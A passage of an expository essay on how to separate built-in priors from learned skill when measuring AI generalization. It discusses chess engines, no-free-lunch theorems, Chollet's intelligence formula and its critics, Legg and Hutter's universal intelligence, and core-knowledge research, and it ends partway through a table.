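# Separating built-in priors from learned skill when measuring generalization in AI systems

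## Priors, experience and skill

Generalization is success on cases that a learner did not encounter while learning. Engineers usually measure it in AI systems by counting correct answers on a test, but the score is hard to interpret on its own because a system can earn a high one through knowledge it had from the outset, long practice on similar cases, or an ability to cope with something new. A *prior* is whatever a learner brings to a task before it receives the task's data, whether it came from evolution, an engineer or earlier learning. *Experience* is the relevant information the learner then receives about the task. *Skill* is how well the learner performs the task, regardless of how it came to perform that way.

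Chess is a convenient example because players have Elo ratings, and the gap between two ratings predicts how often one player will beat the other. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) describes a neural network that reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, in fast online games against people. A human grandmaster with the same rating on the same site plays equally well, so the rating does not distinguish the two.

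The network and a human player have different histories. The network was trained on 10 million games in which Stockfish 16, one of the strongest chess engines, had estimated the value of every legal move in every position. The analysis produced 15.3 billion values and took the equivalent of about 24 years of continuous computation. A person who played ten games a day for forty years would play 146,000 games, about one for every 68 in the network's training data, and would rarely learn how good the unplayed moves were.

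Chollet (2019) notes in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that no one is born knowing chess. A person who plays well must have learned the game using a general ability that they could have used to learn something else. A grandmaster's rating is therefore decent evidence of intelligence, but the same rating isn't for a program, which can reach it without a general ability to learn.

The version of Stockfish that won the 2016 computer chess championship relied mostly on built-in priors. According to Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, people had given it values for the pieces, terms for pawn structure and king safety, a book of openings, and a table of perfect moves for every position with six or fewer pieces left. Their own program, DeepMind's AlphaZero, had none of these and learned chess from 44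 million games against itself. In April 2026, one list of computer ratings put Stockfish at 3652 and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modeled on AlphaZero, at 3444, according to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026). The contrast is now less clear, because knowledge that people once wrote into Stockfish by hand now reaches it through training data. Stockfish evaluates positions with a neural network, which its developers trained, as Ruoss and colleagues note, on the judgments of an older Stockfish that used human rules of thumb.

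Changing the board can reveal differences that the rating does not show. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a network of the same size as the grandmaster-level one. They removed from its training data positions that only a pawn promotion can produce, such as a board with three white queens, and then tested it on those positions. The share of its moves that were legal fell from 100 percent on ordinary boards to 97 percent on boards with extra pieces, and the share that matched Stockfish's first choice fell from 56 to 30 percent. Part of the drop may come from the stage of the game rather than the unfamiliar board, because extra pieces turn up late in games. The network also played Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back rank, worse than engines that search through future moves.

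### Why every learner needs a bias

Examples change a learner during training but only produce a score during a test. In a neural network, training changes the weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. A test measures generalization to the extent that its cases are new, and often some are not. In the chess study by Ruoss and colleagues, 14.7 percent of the ordinary test boards also appeared in the training data, mostly positions from the first few moves. They kept these boards because removing them would have changed the mix of positions. Only 1.33 percent of their puzzles appeared in the training data, and the network solved 95.4 percent of all the puzzles, so recall of training positions explains very little of that result.

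If every test case is new, it is not obvious what could justify a learner's predictions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) give a small example in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*. A bowl of oatmeal is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight possible bowls. Somebody has tasted six of them and liked none. Each of the other two could be liked or disliked, so there are four possible outcomes. The table compares a rule that predicts both will be disliked with a rule that predicts both will be liked.

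| How the two untasted bowls turn out | Mistakes if the rule predicts "bad, bad" | Mistakes if the rule predicts "tasty, tasty" |
|---|---|---|
| bad, bad | 0 | 2 |
| bad, tasty | 1 | 1 |
| tasty, bad | 1 | 1 |
| tasty, tasty | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 1 out of 2 | 1 out of 2 |

If the four outcomes are equally likely, both rules get half their predictions wrong on average, as does any other rule, including a coin toss. Any prediction for an untasted bowl matches exactly two of the four outcomes. The same reasoning applies to larger problems. With *m* possible inputs and *n* labelled ones, there are 2^(*m*−*n*) ways to complete the labelling, and for each unlabelled input, exactly half of them assign one label and half the other.

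Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved what is now called the no-free-lunch theorem. Loosely, for any two learning algorithms, there are as many problems on which the first makes fewer errors on unseen cases as problems on which the second does. This applies even to cross-validation, the standard practice of choosing the algorithm that does best on held-back training data. Wolpert compared it with "anti-cross-validation", which chooses the algorithm that does worst, and showed that the two perform equally well by this count.

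This result depends on the assumption that the four outcomes are equally likely. If "bad, bad" instead has a probability of 0.7 and the other three have 0.1 each, the rule that expects more of the same has an expected error rate of 0.2, and the contrary rule has 0.8. The 0.7 must come from something other than the six tasted bowls, because all four outcomes fit those six perfectly.

How much the theorem matters is disputed. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object, as others had in the 1990s, that a uniform distribution over all possible problems amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, because the next label stays at fifty-fifty however many examples one has seen. Wolpert knew this, and argued only that anyone who prefers one algorithm must justify the uneven distribution that favours it. He never claimed that all algorithms do equally well in practice. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that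 he must justify the even distribution too, and they seem to be right, since "all labellings are equally likely" is itself a strong claim about the world. A weaker result doesn't depend on that assumption. For any rule that draws conclusions from data alone, there is some problem on which it does badly and another rule does well.

So a learner needs something besides data. Tom Mitchell made this point in 1980 and called this addition *bias*. Gordon and desJardins quote his definition of it as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the examples. The usual term today is *inductive bias*, a learner's tendency to prefer some generalizations over others that fit the same data equally well. The word "bias" does not imply unfairness here. Gordon and desJardins also treat choosing a bias as a search problem, and a system might carry out that search itself.

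Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that a learner's bias does not have to be specialised for each kind of problem. Engineers used to cite the no-free-lunch theorem as a reason to build a new kind of learner for each one, but real problems are nothing like a uniform sample of all possible problems. The paper measures this difference using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string of data. Fewer than one in a thousand of all possible strings can be shortened by eleven bits or more, whereas real datasets compress well. In one experiment, the researchers took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays, turned each row into a small image with one pixel per column, and trained a type of network designed for photographs. It predicted well, although the images had no spatial structure.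 They calculate that a shared preference for simple patterns accounts for nearly all of this.

They conclude that the no-free-lunch theorems "should play no part" in debates about how to build models. This is fair with respect to the uniform assumption. But they recommend a flexible learner with a preference for simplicity, which is itself an inductive bias. Their results are consistent with Mitchell's point and show that one fairly generic bias can work for a great many real problems.

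### Three meanings of "prior"

The word "prior" covers at least three things in this literature, and arguments go wrong when a writer slides from one to another.

In Bayesian statistics a prior is a probability distribution over hypotheses, fixed before the data come in. This is the most exact meaning, and it allows a rough rate of exchange between priors and data. Goldblum and colleagues use a standard guarantee for a hypothesis *h* with prior probability P(*h*), after *n* examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error on new cases exceeds the error on the training cases by no more than

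√[ (ln 1/P(*h*) + ln 1/δ) / 2*n* ].

With δ at 0.01, the numerator is about 11.5 for a learner that gave the hypothesis a prior probability of one in a thousand, and about 18.4 for a learner that gave it one in a million. The second learner therefore needs 1.6 times as many examples for the same guarantee. This is an upper bound, so real learners may need fewer examples, but it shows how a good prior and more data can substitute for each other.

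A prior can also be a structural bias in the design of the learner or its training method. For example, the way an engineer connects the parts of a network makes some patterns easy to learn and others hard. Nobody writes down a probability distribution, but sampling can sometimes recover one. Goldblum and colleagues gave GPT-2, an early language model, random weights and had it generate short strings of two symbols without any training. Simple repeating strings came out exponentially more often than complex ones.

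A prior can also be stored knowledge, meaning particular facts that a learner holds about its task. Stockfish's table of endgame moves is a clear example. Anyone can look up a position in the table and check whether the entry is correct, whereas a structural bias has no entries to check.

In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, Marcus (2018) similarly writes cognition as a function f(*a*, *r*, *k*, *e*) of innate algorithms (*a*), innate representational formats (*r*), innate knowledge (*k*), and experience (*e*). The first two are structural, while the third is stored knowledge. In a true blank slate, *k* and *r* would be zero and *a* would be close to zero. Marcus cites the no-free-lunch theorem to support the claim that *a* can never reach zero.

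Two systems with "strong priors" may have almost nothing in common, because priors differ in how later data can affect them. If a network's architecture cannot express a pattern, no number of examples will teach it that pattern, just as a Bayesian who gives a hypothesis zero probability will never come to believe it. Enough evidence will override a softer preference. Stored facts that are false can be corrected one at a time.

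### One state, two histories

All three meanings contain the word "before", and that raises the question of before what. A coin gives the cleanest illustration.

Let *p* be a coin's chance of landing heads. A common way to describe a belief about *p* is a Beta distribution, Beta(*a*, *b*). Its density is proportional to *p*^(*a*−1)(1−*p*)^(*b*−1). Each head adds one to *a*, each tail adds one to *b*, and the predicted chance of heads on the next toss is *a*/(*a*+*b*).

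One learner starts with the belief Beta(9,1) about *p*, a coin's probability of landing heads. Before seeing any tosses, it predicts heads with probability 0.9. Another learner starts with Beta(1,1), which treats every value of *p* as equally plausible, and predicts heads with probability 0.5. After it sees eight tosses, all heads, its belief is also Beta(9,1), and it predicts heads with probability 0.9.

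From here on the two learners respond identically to any sequence of tosses. If both see a tail, for example, both move to Beta(9,2), which gives heads a probability of about 0.82. No test that begins now can therefore reveal which of them had the strong prior and which had the experience. Only their histories can show this, and only after someone picks a *starting point*, the moment chosen as the beginning of learning. If the starting point is after the eighth toss, the second learner has a strong prior and no experience.

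The example is idealised in that the learner's entire state is two numbers. A person who had watched the eight tosses might also remember the room, and an examiner could ask about it. Real learners may carry traces of how they came to know things, but they don't necessarily do so.

### Hard cases

Convolution is the textbook example of an engineered prior. *The Good, The Efficient and the Inductive Biases* (2024) explains that each unit in a fully connected layer of an image network has separate weights for every position in the picture, so the network must learn to detect an edge separately in each place. A convolutional layer processes one small patch at a time (locality) and applies the same weights to every patch (weight sharing). With this design, engineers build in the assumption that an edge is the same feature wherever it appears.

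*The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks* (2026) calculates exactly how much experience weight sharing saves in a simplified model. It compares two networks that look at the same patches and differ only in whether they share weights. When different positions in the input are uncorrelated, the network without sharing follows exactly the same path through training but needs exactly P times as many steps, where P is a fixed number. Each step uses fresh data, so it also needs P times as much data. But when positions are correlated, as neighbouring parts of a photograph are, the network that shares weights ends up with a higher error than the other network at the same learning rate.

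Networks can also learn from data the kind of structure that designers often build in. Fully connected networks had long failed to discover convolution without special help. *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks* (2022) describes some that do, developing small local filters that repeat across the image, provided the training images have the right kind of local structure. The same filters can therefore be a prior in one network and learned from experience in another. Learning them usually takes more resources than building them in. *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch* (2020) reports that a weaker bias requires more data, more computation and larger models.

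The rules of chess are a different sort of prior, closer to stored knowledge. Silver and colleagues describe AlphaZero as learning *tabula rasa*, with "no domain knowledge except the game rules". Their appendix gives a fuller account of what they built in. The program had the complete rules and used them to play out possible continuations in its search. They matched the shape of its inputs and outputs to the grid of the board. They also used the typical number of legal moves to set the amount of random exploration, and the typical length of a game to set the point at which the program called a draw.

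Marcus objects that AlphaZero is no blank slate. He also counts as built in its search procedure, a method of sampling future lines of play that DeepMind's programmers supplied. In his view AlphaZero demonstrates "the power of building in the right stuff to begin with." He is right that it was not a blank slate, but the evidence is mixed on whether each built-in piece was necessary. Silver and colleagues tried replacing the board-shaped output for chess and shogi with a plain list of moves. Training was slightly slower, but the result was almost the same. Two years later DeepMind removed the rules as well. Its program MuZero, introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), learned its own model of each game from play and matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi. MuZero thus replaced the built-in rules with experience without losing skill, but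 its search was still built in.

AlphaZero's generality also depends on whether the learner is the algorithm or the trained network. The algorithm mastered three games, starting afresh on each with modest priors. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, however, and *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. If the chess network is the learner, its experience of 44 million chess games is of little use in Go.

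Meta-learning, or learning to learn, makes it ambiguous whether a system's starting point is a prior or a result of experience. Engineers train a network on many related tasks to find initial weights that let it learn another task of the same family from a few examples. Those weights are a prior for the new task, but across the whole procedure they are a product of extensive experience. For example, a learner might watch thousands of coins from one mint and find that Beta(9,1) describes how their biases vary. It would then predict heads with probability 0.9 for a new coin from that mint, having never seen that coin land. Chollet separates priors about how to learn from priors about the world. When comparing machines with people, he would control only for priors about the world, because he counts priors about how to learn as part of intelligence. He concedes that the boundary is partly subjective,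 since knowledge also makes learning easier.

Pretraining is the case that matters most for current AI. In this first and largest stage of training, a language model learns to predict text from an enormous and varied collection. All of that text counts as experience if we measure from the model's initial random weights, but as prior if we measure from the moment a user types a question.

In chess, the two descriptions can differ widely even though both fit the same facts. Ruoss and colleagues included GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct in their comparison, an older OpenAI language model trained on general text and then on examples of following instructions. It reached a rating of 1755 against other programs. Counting experience from the beginning of the game, the model has none, yet it plays better than many club players. If the count starts at random weights instead, its experience is extensive, because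 its training data presumably included a vast number of published games.

Researchers can sometimes divide a trained model's tendencies between its design and its training, because they can go back and examine the model before training, which they can't do with a person. Goldblum and colleagues did this for GPT-2's preference for simple strings. The model had the preference with random weights, and pretraining made it stronger, so part of it came from the design and part from the text. Testing only the pretrained model would have revealed the preference but could not have separated the two parts.

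### Possible starting points

A person and a model each have several plausible starting points, and each choice sorts the same history differently.

| Learner | Starting point | What counts as prior | What counts as experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Conception | The genome, and through it evolution | Everything sensed, in the womb and afterwards |
| Person | Birth | The genome, growth in the womb, anything sensed there | Everything since birth |
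| Person | Adulthood, at the first sight of a chessboard | Language, schooling, every other game | Lessons and games of chess |
| Model | Random weights | The architecture, the training method, the engineers' know-how | All training data |
| Model | After pretraining | The above, and whatever the text left in the weights | Later training, and the contents of conversations |
| Model | Start of a conversation | All training | The conversation |

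Choosing conception or birth as the starting point can change whether an ability counts as a prior. Marcus cites a 2017 study in which human fetuses late in pregnancy could tell a face from an inverted face, and he takes this as evidence of an ability that precedes any experience of faces. The ability is a prior by definition if the starting point is birth, but if it is conception, one must also show that nothing in the womb could have taught it. Marcus makes a similar argument about newborns, who can distinguish speech from closely matched artificial sounds even though the detail needed to tell them apart is unlikely to reach the womb.

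Even a model with random weights reflects some prior knowledge, because people choose its architecture, training method and data before training starts, often after years of work on the same kind of problem. For example, DeepMind's 2017 paper on learning Go "without human knowledge" had seventeen authors. Marcus observes that most of them knew the game well and that one was a European champion.

Everyday comparisons of learning speed can easily miss differences in starting point. An adult may learn an unfamiliar board game in an afternoon while a network needs millions of games, but this comparison counts the adult's experience only from adulthood and the network's from random weights. If we count from the adult's birth, twenty years of seeing, talking and playing other games also become possible experience. A language model may appear to learn a game from a single page of rules if we count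 only from the start of a conversation.

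## Chollet's formula for skill-acquisition efficiency

Chollet's 2019 formula discounts a system's skill at a task for the priors and experience used to reach it. He argues that developers can raise skill by writing knowledge of the task into the system or by training it on more data. With an unlimited supply of either, they can reach any level of performance on the task without making the system better at anything else.

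A lookup table can reach high skill through data alone. It stores situations with a good response to each, and for a new situation it returns the response stored for the most similar one. It generalizes only to situations close to its entries, and adding entries doesn't improve this ability. But the developers of a program that plays a video game can generate as many situations as they want, and a dense enough table will play very well.

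Chollet thought the deep-learning systems of 2019 were much like this. OpenAI Five, which played the team video game Dota 2, beat top human players after the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and when OpenAI let the public play against it, players below champion level found strategies within days that reliably beat it. Chollet allowed that later methods might generalize better, but argued that high scores achieved with unlimited data could not show that they did.

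Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *AI Evaluation*, describes a program whose skill came from knowledge its programmers built in. Two researchers wrote it in 2003 in fewer than 1,000 lines, and it averaged about 96 on a dozen IQ tests, close to the human average of 100. They had looked at the kinds of question beforehand and programmed a method for each, and they said the program was not intelligent.

Those test questions were new to the program itself. In Chollet's terms, it showed *system-centric generalization*, which is success on cases that are new to the system, but not *developer-aware generalization*, which is success on tasks that neither the system nor its developers had seen or prepared for. The psychologist Detterman used this idea before it had that name, when he proposed in 2011 to give IQ tests to Watson, IBM's quiz-playing computer, at two levels. Programmers could see the types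 of test in advance at one level but not at the other, and he would call a computer truly intelligent only if it passed without that help.

### Tasks, systems and skill programs

In Chollet's formula, a *task* generates situations and scores the responses to them. In chess, a situation is a board position and a response is a move. An *intelligent system* is the learner, and it responds to situations only through a *skill program* that it writes. For example, if the system is a method for training neural networks, the skill program is the trained network.

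During training, the task presents a situation, the current skill program responds, and the task returns feedback. The system then updates itself and writes a new program. The sequence of situations, responses and feedback is the *curriculum*. When the curriculum ends, the system writes a final program, which responds to a separate series of situations without further help from the system. Skill is that program's average total score over all possible evaluations, and the task counts as solved when skill reaches a threshold, θ.

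This arrangement attributes skill to the program and intelligence to the system that wrote it. It doesn't fit a child taking an exam, because the child keeps learning while answering. Chollet would treat the exam as more training, but without feedback. For simplicity, he assumes that the system starts every task from the same built-in state and carries nothing over from earlier tasks.

### Counting information in bits

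To compare priors with experience, Chollet measures both using Kolmogorov complexity, which he calls *algorithmic complexity*. The complexity of a string *s*, written H(*s*), is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A string of a trillion zeros has a low H because a short program can print zeros in a loop. A record of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has an H of about a trillion bits.

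The relative version, H(*s*₁|*s*₂), is the length of the shortest program that produces *s*₁ given *s*₂ as input. If *s*₂ contains a copy of *s*₁, this length is close to zero. If the two strings have nothing in common, it is about as large as H(*s*₁). Any program can be written as a string of bits, so the same quantity can measure how much of a task's solution a learner already contains.

Let Sol be the shortest skill program that reaches the threshold θ, and let IS₀ be the complete system at the start of training. The priors are then

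P = [H(Sol) − H(Sol | IS₀)] / H(Sol).

P, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the share of the solution that the starting system supplies. Irrelevant knowledge barely affects it, so adding a cookery book to a chess learner leaves its P for chess almost unchanged.

Experience accumulates step by step. At step *t* the system is in state IS*ₜ* and receives data*ₜ*, and the experience it gains is

E*ₜ* = H(Sol | IS*ₜ*) − H(Sol | IS*ₜ*, data*ₜ*).

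Total experience, E, is the sum of the information received at each step that is relevant to the solution and new to the learner, divided by H(Sol). If a fast learner learns everything useful in ten steps, another ninety steps of the same material add nothing to its E. For a slow learner that needs all hundred steps, all hundred count. If it must see the same 50-bit lesson four times before learning any of it, those four exposures add 200 bits to the sum. Because such repeats count, E can be greater than 1.

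*Generalization difficulty*, GD, measures how far the evaluation departs from the training. Let TrainSol be the shortest program that responds perfectly to the training situations. Then

GD = H(Sol | TrainSol) / H(Sol).

Chollet describes generalization difficulty (GD) as the fraction of the solution explained by TrainSol, the simplest program that fits the training situations, but his formula gives the fraction that TrainSol leaves unexplained. If TrainSol also passes the evaluation, GD is zero.

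Chollet illustrates the opposite case with points on a line. A learner sees that −0.75 is labeled "false" and 0.15 is labeled "true". One of the shortest rules that fits is "true if the number is above zero", but it fails on the next point, −0.1, which is labeled "true". A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. In his view, preparing for an uncertain future means keeping information that the shortest summary of the past would throw away.

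This version is system-centric, since it takes no account of what the system contained at the start. The developer-aware version adds the starting system:

GD(IS) = H(Sol | TrainSol, IS₀) / H(Sol).

Under developer-aware GD, knowledge that a developer built in makes the task count as easier. The starting system alone leaves a share 1 − P of the solution unexplained. Adding TrainSol can't increase that share, so developer-aware GD can't exceed 1 − P, apart from small constants.

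### The whole measure

The intelligence of a system over a range of tasks, its *scope*, is

I = average over tasks of [ ω · θ · Σ Pr(C) · GD(IS) / (P + E) ].

The sum runs over every curriculum C that brings the system to the threshold, weighted by its probability Pr(C), so a system that often fails to reach the threshold scores lower. The weight ω is the value the evaluator places on solving the task. Schematically, each task contributes skill × GD / (P + E). Chollet also gives a version that replaces the threshold with the highest skill the system can attain.

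Suppose two systems reach equal skill on a task whose shortest solution is 1,000 bits long. The figures are invented.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied by the starting system | 600 bits, P = 0.6 | 100 bits, P = 0.1 |
| Supplied by experience | 300 bits, E = 0.3 | 500 bits, E = 0.5 |
| Left open by the starting system and TrainSol | 100 bits, GD = 0.1 | 400 bits, GD = 0.4 |
| GD / (P + E) | 0.1 / 0.9 = 0.11 | 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.67 |

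System B scores six times as high as System A, even though it needed more experience, because it started with much less prior knowledge and had more to learn. A's priors lower its score both by raising the denominator and by limiting GD to 0.4. With the same experience, A could score at most 0.4/0.9, or 0.44.

Apart from luck, everything in a finished program comes from the learner's starting state or its data. A learner that wrote the shortest solution would therefore have a P + E, the total in the denominator, of roughly 1 or more. A and B have lower totals, so they must have reached the threshold with other, longer programs, which the definitions allow.

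### When two systems can be compared

Chollet would compare two systems only if they can learn the same tasks, because efficiency at chess and efficiency at driving can't be measured on the same scale. The comparison must also fix a level of skill that both can reach. Otherwise, a system that stops early at a mediocre level might look more efficient than one that goes on to master the task. The systems should also have similar priors. Under these conditions, the more intelligent system is the one that needs less experience, on average, to reach the fixed skill level.

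In principle, Chollet's formula can compare systems with different priors, because P, the term for priors, is in the denominator. But he thought it would generally be impractical to measure P in full, so in practice the systems need similar priors. He therefore recommended that a test list the priors it assumes, that systems with more extensive priors not take it, and that anyone reading the results treat systems with fewer priors as disadvantaged. If learning is counted from the start of the test, the rule against more extensive priors would exclude a pretrained language model, because the model starts with far more knowledge than any such list would contain.

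In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) asks whether a student who learns quickly but slows down at 90 percent mastery is more intelligent than one who starts slowly but is faster from there on. Chollet's formula partly answers this objection by fixing a level of skill. The answer then depends on the threshold, so the ranking could reverse between 90 and 99 percent. This is a limitation, but it follows from the decision to measure intelligence relative to a stated goal.

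Chen also objects that children learn faster than adults, so intelligence would decline with age under this definition. The formula could rank a child above an adult, especially since adults have more priors to discount. Whether that is absurd depends on what "intelligence" is meant to cover. Chen is mistaken in also objecting that the definition assumes unlimited data, because that is what Chollet wants to control for.

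### Can anyone calculate it?

No one can calculate the formula exactly, because no algorithm computes H for every string. Gurevich (2024) adds in *On a measure of intelligence* that no computable function even stays within a fixed distance of H. Compressing a string gives an upper limit on its H, but P depends on the difference between two values of H, and upper limits on both leave that difference unknown.

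H also depends on the reference machine, the fixed computer or programming language on which the programs run. Changing the language alters H by no more than a constant, because a program in one language can translate programs from the other. Chollet relies on this when he calls H machine-independent up to a constant. But the constant can be very large, and Gurevich shows that adding it to both the numerator and denominator of a fraction can greatly change the fraction's value. Suppose GD is 1/100 in one language, and every H in another language is a million bits larger. GD in the second language is then 1,000,001/1,000,100, or almost 1, so the same task goes from nearly the lowest possible difficulty to nearly the highest.

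Adding the same million bits to the worked example changes the scores to about 1,111 for A and 1,667 for B. B is still ahead, but by a factor of 1.5 instead of 6. P and E are both differences, so the million bits cancel out of them before the division by H(Sol), but the bits remain in GD and make up nearly all of it. The ranking then depends almost entirely on which system has the smaller P + E.

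The student in the dialogue suggests choosing one language with as little built-in information as possible, and Gurevich accepts this in principle. Such a language would rule out the million-bit case but still leave H uncomputable. He points out that the paper proves no theorems with its formulas, and thinks the approach doesn't really depend on them. He finds it hard to deny that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence.

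That seems the right way to read the formula. It states exactly what an evaluator should want to know, and an evaluator can see without calculating H that a score means less when the system's builders had studied the questions. Chollet presents the definition as a useful model, not the only correct one. He also concedes that ARC, the set of puzzles he published with it, has no measure of generalization difficulty. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that when a set of puzzles is used in place of the formula, the result may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle rather than general intelligence.

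### Knowledge priors and meta-learning priors

Chollet's text and formula differ on which priors to discount. The text divides human priors into low-level priors about the body, such as reflexes; *knowledge priors* about the world, such as the expectation that it contains solid objects; and *meta-learning priors* about how to learn, such as the assumption that information comes in modules arranged in a hierarchy. In the text, Chollet exempts meta-learning priors from the discount because he considers them part of intelligence itself.

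The formula contains no such exception. IS₀ includes the system's starting memory, the procedure by which it updates itself, and the procedure by which it writes skill programs. If any of these makes Sol shorter to describe, P goes up. A learning method that favours modular programs will therefore raise P on tasks with modular solutions, because that preference shortens the description of the solution. A method that has no bearing on the solution leaves P unchanged, but it also doesn't help with the task.

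The same problem is more severe for developer-aware GD. Suppose a system's learning method can work out the full solution (Sol) from the simplest program that fits the training situations (TrainSol). A very short program can then produce Sol by running that method on TrainSol, so GD is close to zero. GD therefore falls as the system gets better at generalizing from training to evaluation.

The effect on the score can be large. Suppose 100 of System A's 600 prior bits come from its method of learning, and its training supplies none of the same information. Exempting those bits would lower P to 0.5 and raise GD to 0.2, which would raise A's ratio from 0.11 to 0.25.

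As written, Chollet's formula counts meta-learning priors against a learner. Conditioning only on the system's stored knowledge would exempt them, but someone would then have to sort the system's contents into knowledge and method. The formula doesn't specify how to do this, and the boundary is partly subjective. Chollet's example is the brain's machinery for navigating in two dimensions, which could count as either.

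### One number for two kinds of information

Adding P to E treats a bit of prior information and a bit of experience as interchangeable. This has some justification, because a prior probability can be converted into bits. A learner that gives the right solution a prior probability of one in a thousand needs about 10 more bits to identify it, and one that gives it one in a million needs about 20. In principle, the same conversion works for a structural bias or a stored fact.

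Adding P and E also reduces the problem of choosing a starting point. If an evaluator moves the starting point later, whatever the learner has acquired by then shifts from E to P, and the total stays the same if the learner is perfectly efficient. If the learner is inefficient, the total falls, because P reflects what the learner retained and not how long it took. The slow learner that met a 50-bit lesson four times has 200 bits of experience if the count begins before the lesson, but only 50 bits of priors if it begins afterwards. A pretrained model counted from the end of pretraining benefits in the same way, since the repetition in its training no longer adds to the denominator. GD changes too, so the final score could move in either direction.

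As a single number, P also does not show whether the learner can use the information it has. If a program answers a long series of yes-or-no questions and gets every one wrong, its skill is zero, but its P is close to 1 because reversing its answers gives a perfect solution. Chollet says explicitly that the system need not be able to produce the solution used to measure its priors. P measures how much relevant information the system contains, which can be a great deal even when its beliefs are false.

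Gurevich doubts that any one number can sum up general intelligence. He asked Leslie Valiant, a computer scientist who has proposed his own model of human "educability", about the definition. Valiant replied by asking of the model, "what real world phenomenon does it correspond to?" The formula does describe something narrow, namely how efficiently a learner uses information on a stated set of tasks. It is much less clear that this is what people ordinarily mean by intelligence.

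### Measures that do not discount priors

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, took a different approach. They condensed dozens of earlier definitions into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and turned that into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ).

Here π is an agent, μ is an environment that gives it rewards, and V is the total reward the agent can expect there, which is at most 1. K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity. The sum covers every environment with bounded rewards that a computer could simulate. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so one that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one that takes 20 bits about one in a million.

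Legg and Hutter's formula does not subtract priors. It limits the credit for narrow skill gained from priors or training by measuring reward across many environments. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would earn a high reward in chess and little anywhere else, and chess has little weight because it takes many bits to describe. Legg and Hutter show that a very simple agent, which just keeps a table of which actions have earned reward, would score higher.

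Legg and Hutter deliberately left out the resources an agent uses. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they argue, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. This argument concerns computing resources and doesn't settle how to treat priors. They are closer to Chollet on experience, writing that solving a hard problem immediately is a matter of experience rather than intelligence. Their measure reflects the speed of learning indirectly, because an agent that learns slowly collects less reward. But an agent that already knows an environment collects the reward at once, and their formula counts that reward in full. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent whose prior over environments exactly matches the weights in their formula.

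The two formulas also treat simplicity differently. Legg and Hutter weight simple environments heavily so that agents do well, on average, by preferring the simplest explanation. For example, someone who continues 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10 is choosing the simplest rule, although a more complicated formula fits the same numbers and gives 58. In Chollet's measure, that sequence has no generalization difficulty, because the simplest rule that fits the known numbers also predicts the next one correctly.

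Universal intelligence is uncomputable too, and Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing the reference machine can change the relative intelligence of agents. They expected the effect to be small for highly capable agents and simple machines. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) shows that for any single environment, one can choose a reference machine that makes an agent's score depend almost entirely on that environment. Deep Blue would do very well on a machine chosen to favour chess. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) develops a version that a computer can estimate. Any such test must use a finite sample of environments, and Hernández-Orallo points out that most environments would not separate good agents from bad ones, because all agents would score the same or get stuck after a few steps.

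Hernández-Orallo's own research program, *universal psychometrics*, aims to measure the abilities of people, animals, machines, and combinations of them. It defines an ability by a class of tasks and calculates a task's difficulty from the task itself rather than from how many people fail it. He rejects humans as the standard of measurement because IQ tests rely on too many assumptions about the test-taker, as the 2003 computer program showed. He also expects hybrids of people and machines to make the usual categories less useful.

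An early trial gave the same test to people and to Q-learning, a basic method of learning from rewards, using a different interface for each. The results made sense within each group, but the test failed to show the real difference between them. He attributes this to the simplicity of the test. There may be a more basic difficulty, since he also says that a test is harder to build the less one can assume about its subjects. A decade later, *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) still called the search for a universal psychometrics "a colossally difficult endeavour".

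Chollet rejects both projects because he thinks people are specialists. On small maps, people are good at finding the shortest route through a set of points. When asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules, which is to always go to the farthest remaining point. He concludes that intelligence has meaning only relative to a scope of tasks, and that tasks relevant to people are the only scope researchers can currently assess. Testing within that scope requires a list of the priors people start with, which Chollet takes from core knowledge, the hypothesis that infants have a few innate systems for representing things like objects, agents, number and space.

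## What people may be born knowing

Babies cannot report what they know, so any list of human priors depends on indirect evidence. Chollet took his list from *Core knowledge*, an article by the psychologists Spelke and Kinzler (2007), who propose four systems and possibly a fifth, for social partners. Elizabeth Spelke's later book, *What Babies Know* (2022), describes six systems.

*Précis of What Babies Know* (Spelke, 2024) describes core knowledge systems as lying between perception and belief. They work from birth, automatically and without awareness, as perception does. But they concern things nobody can see directly, such as whether an untouched object is solid or what a person is trying to do, and in this they resemble beliefs.

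| System | What it represents | A limit in young children |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Solid bodies that hold together and move along continuous paths | At 10 months, infants don't use differences in shape to work out how many objects a screen is hiding |
| Places | The distances and directions of walls and other boundaries | Disoriented toddlers ignore a brightly coloured wall |
| Number | The approximate size of a set | Newborns distinguish 4 from 12 but not 4 from 8 |
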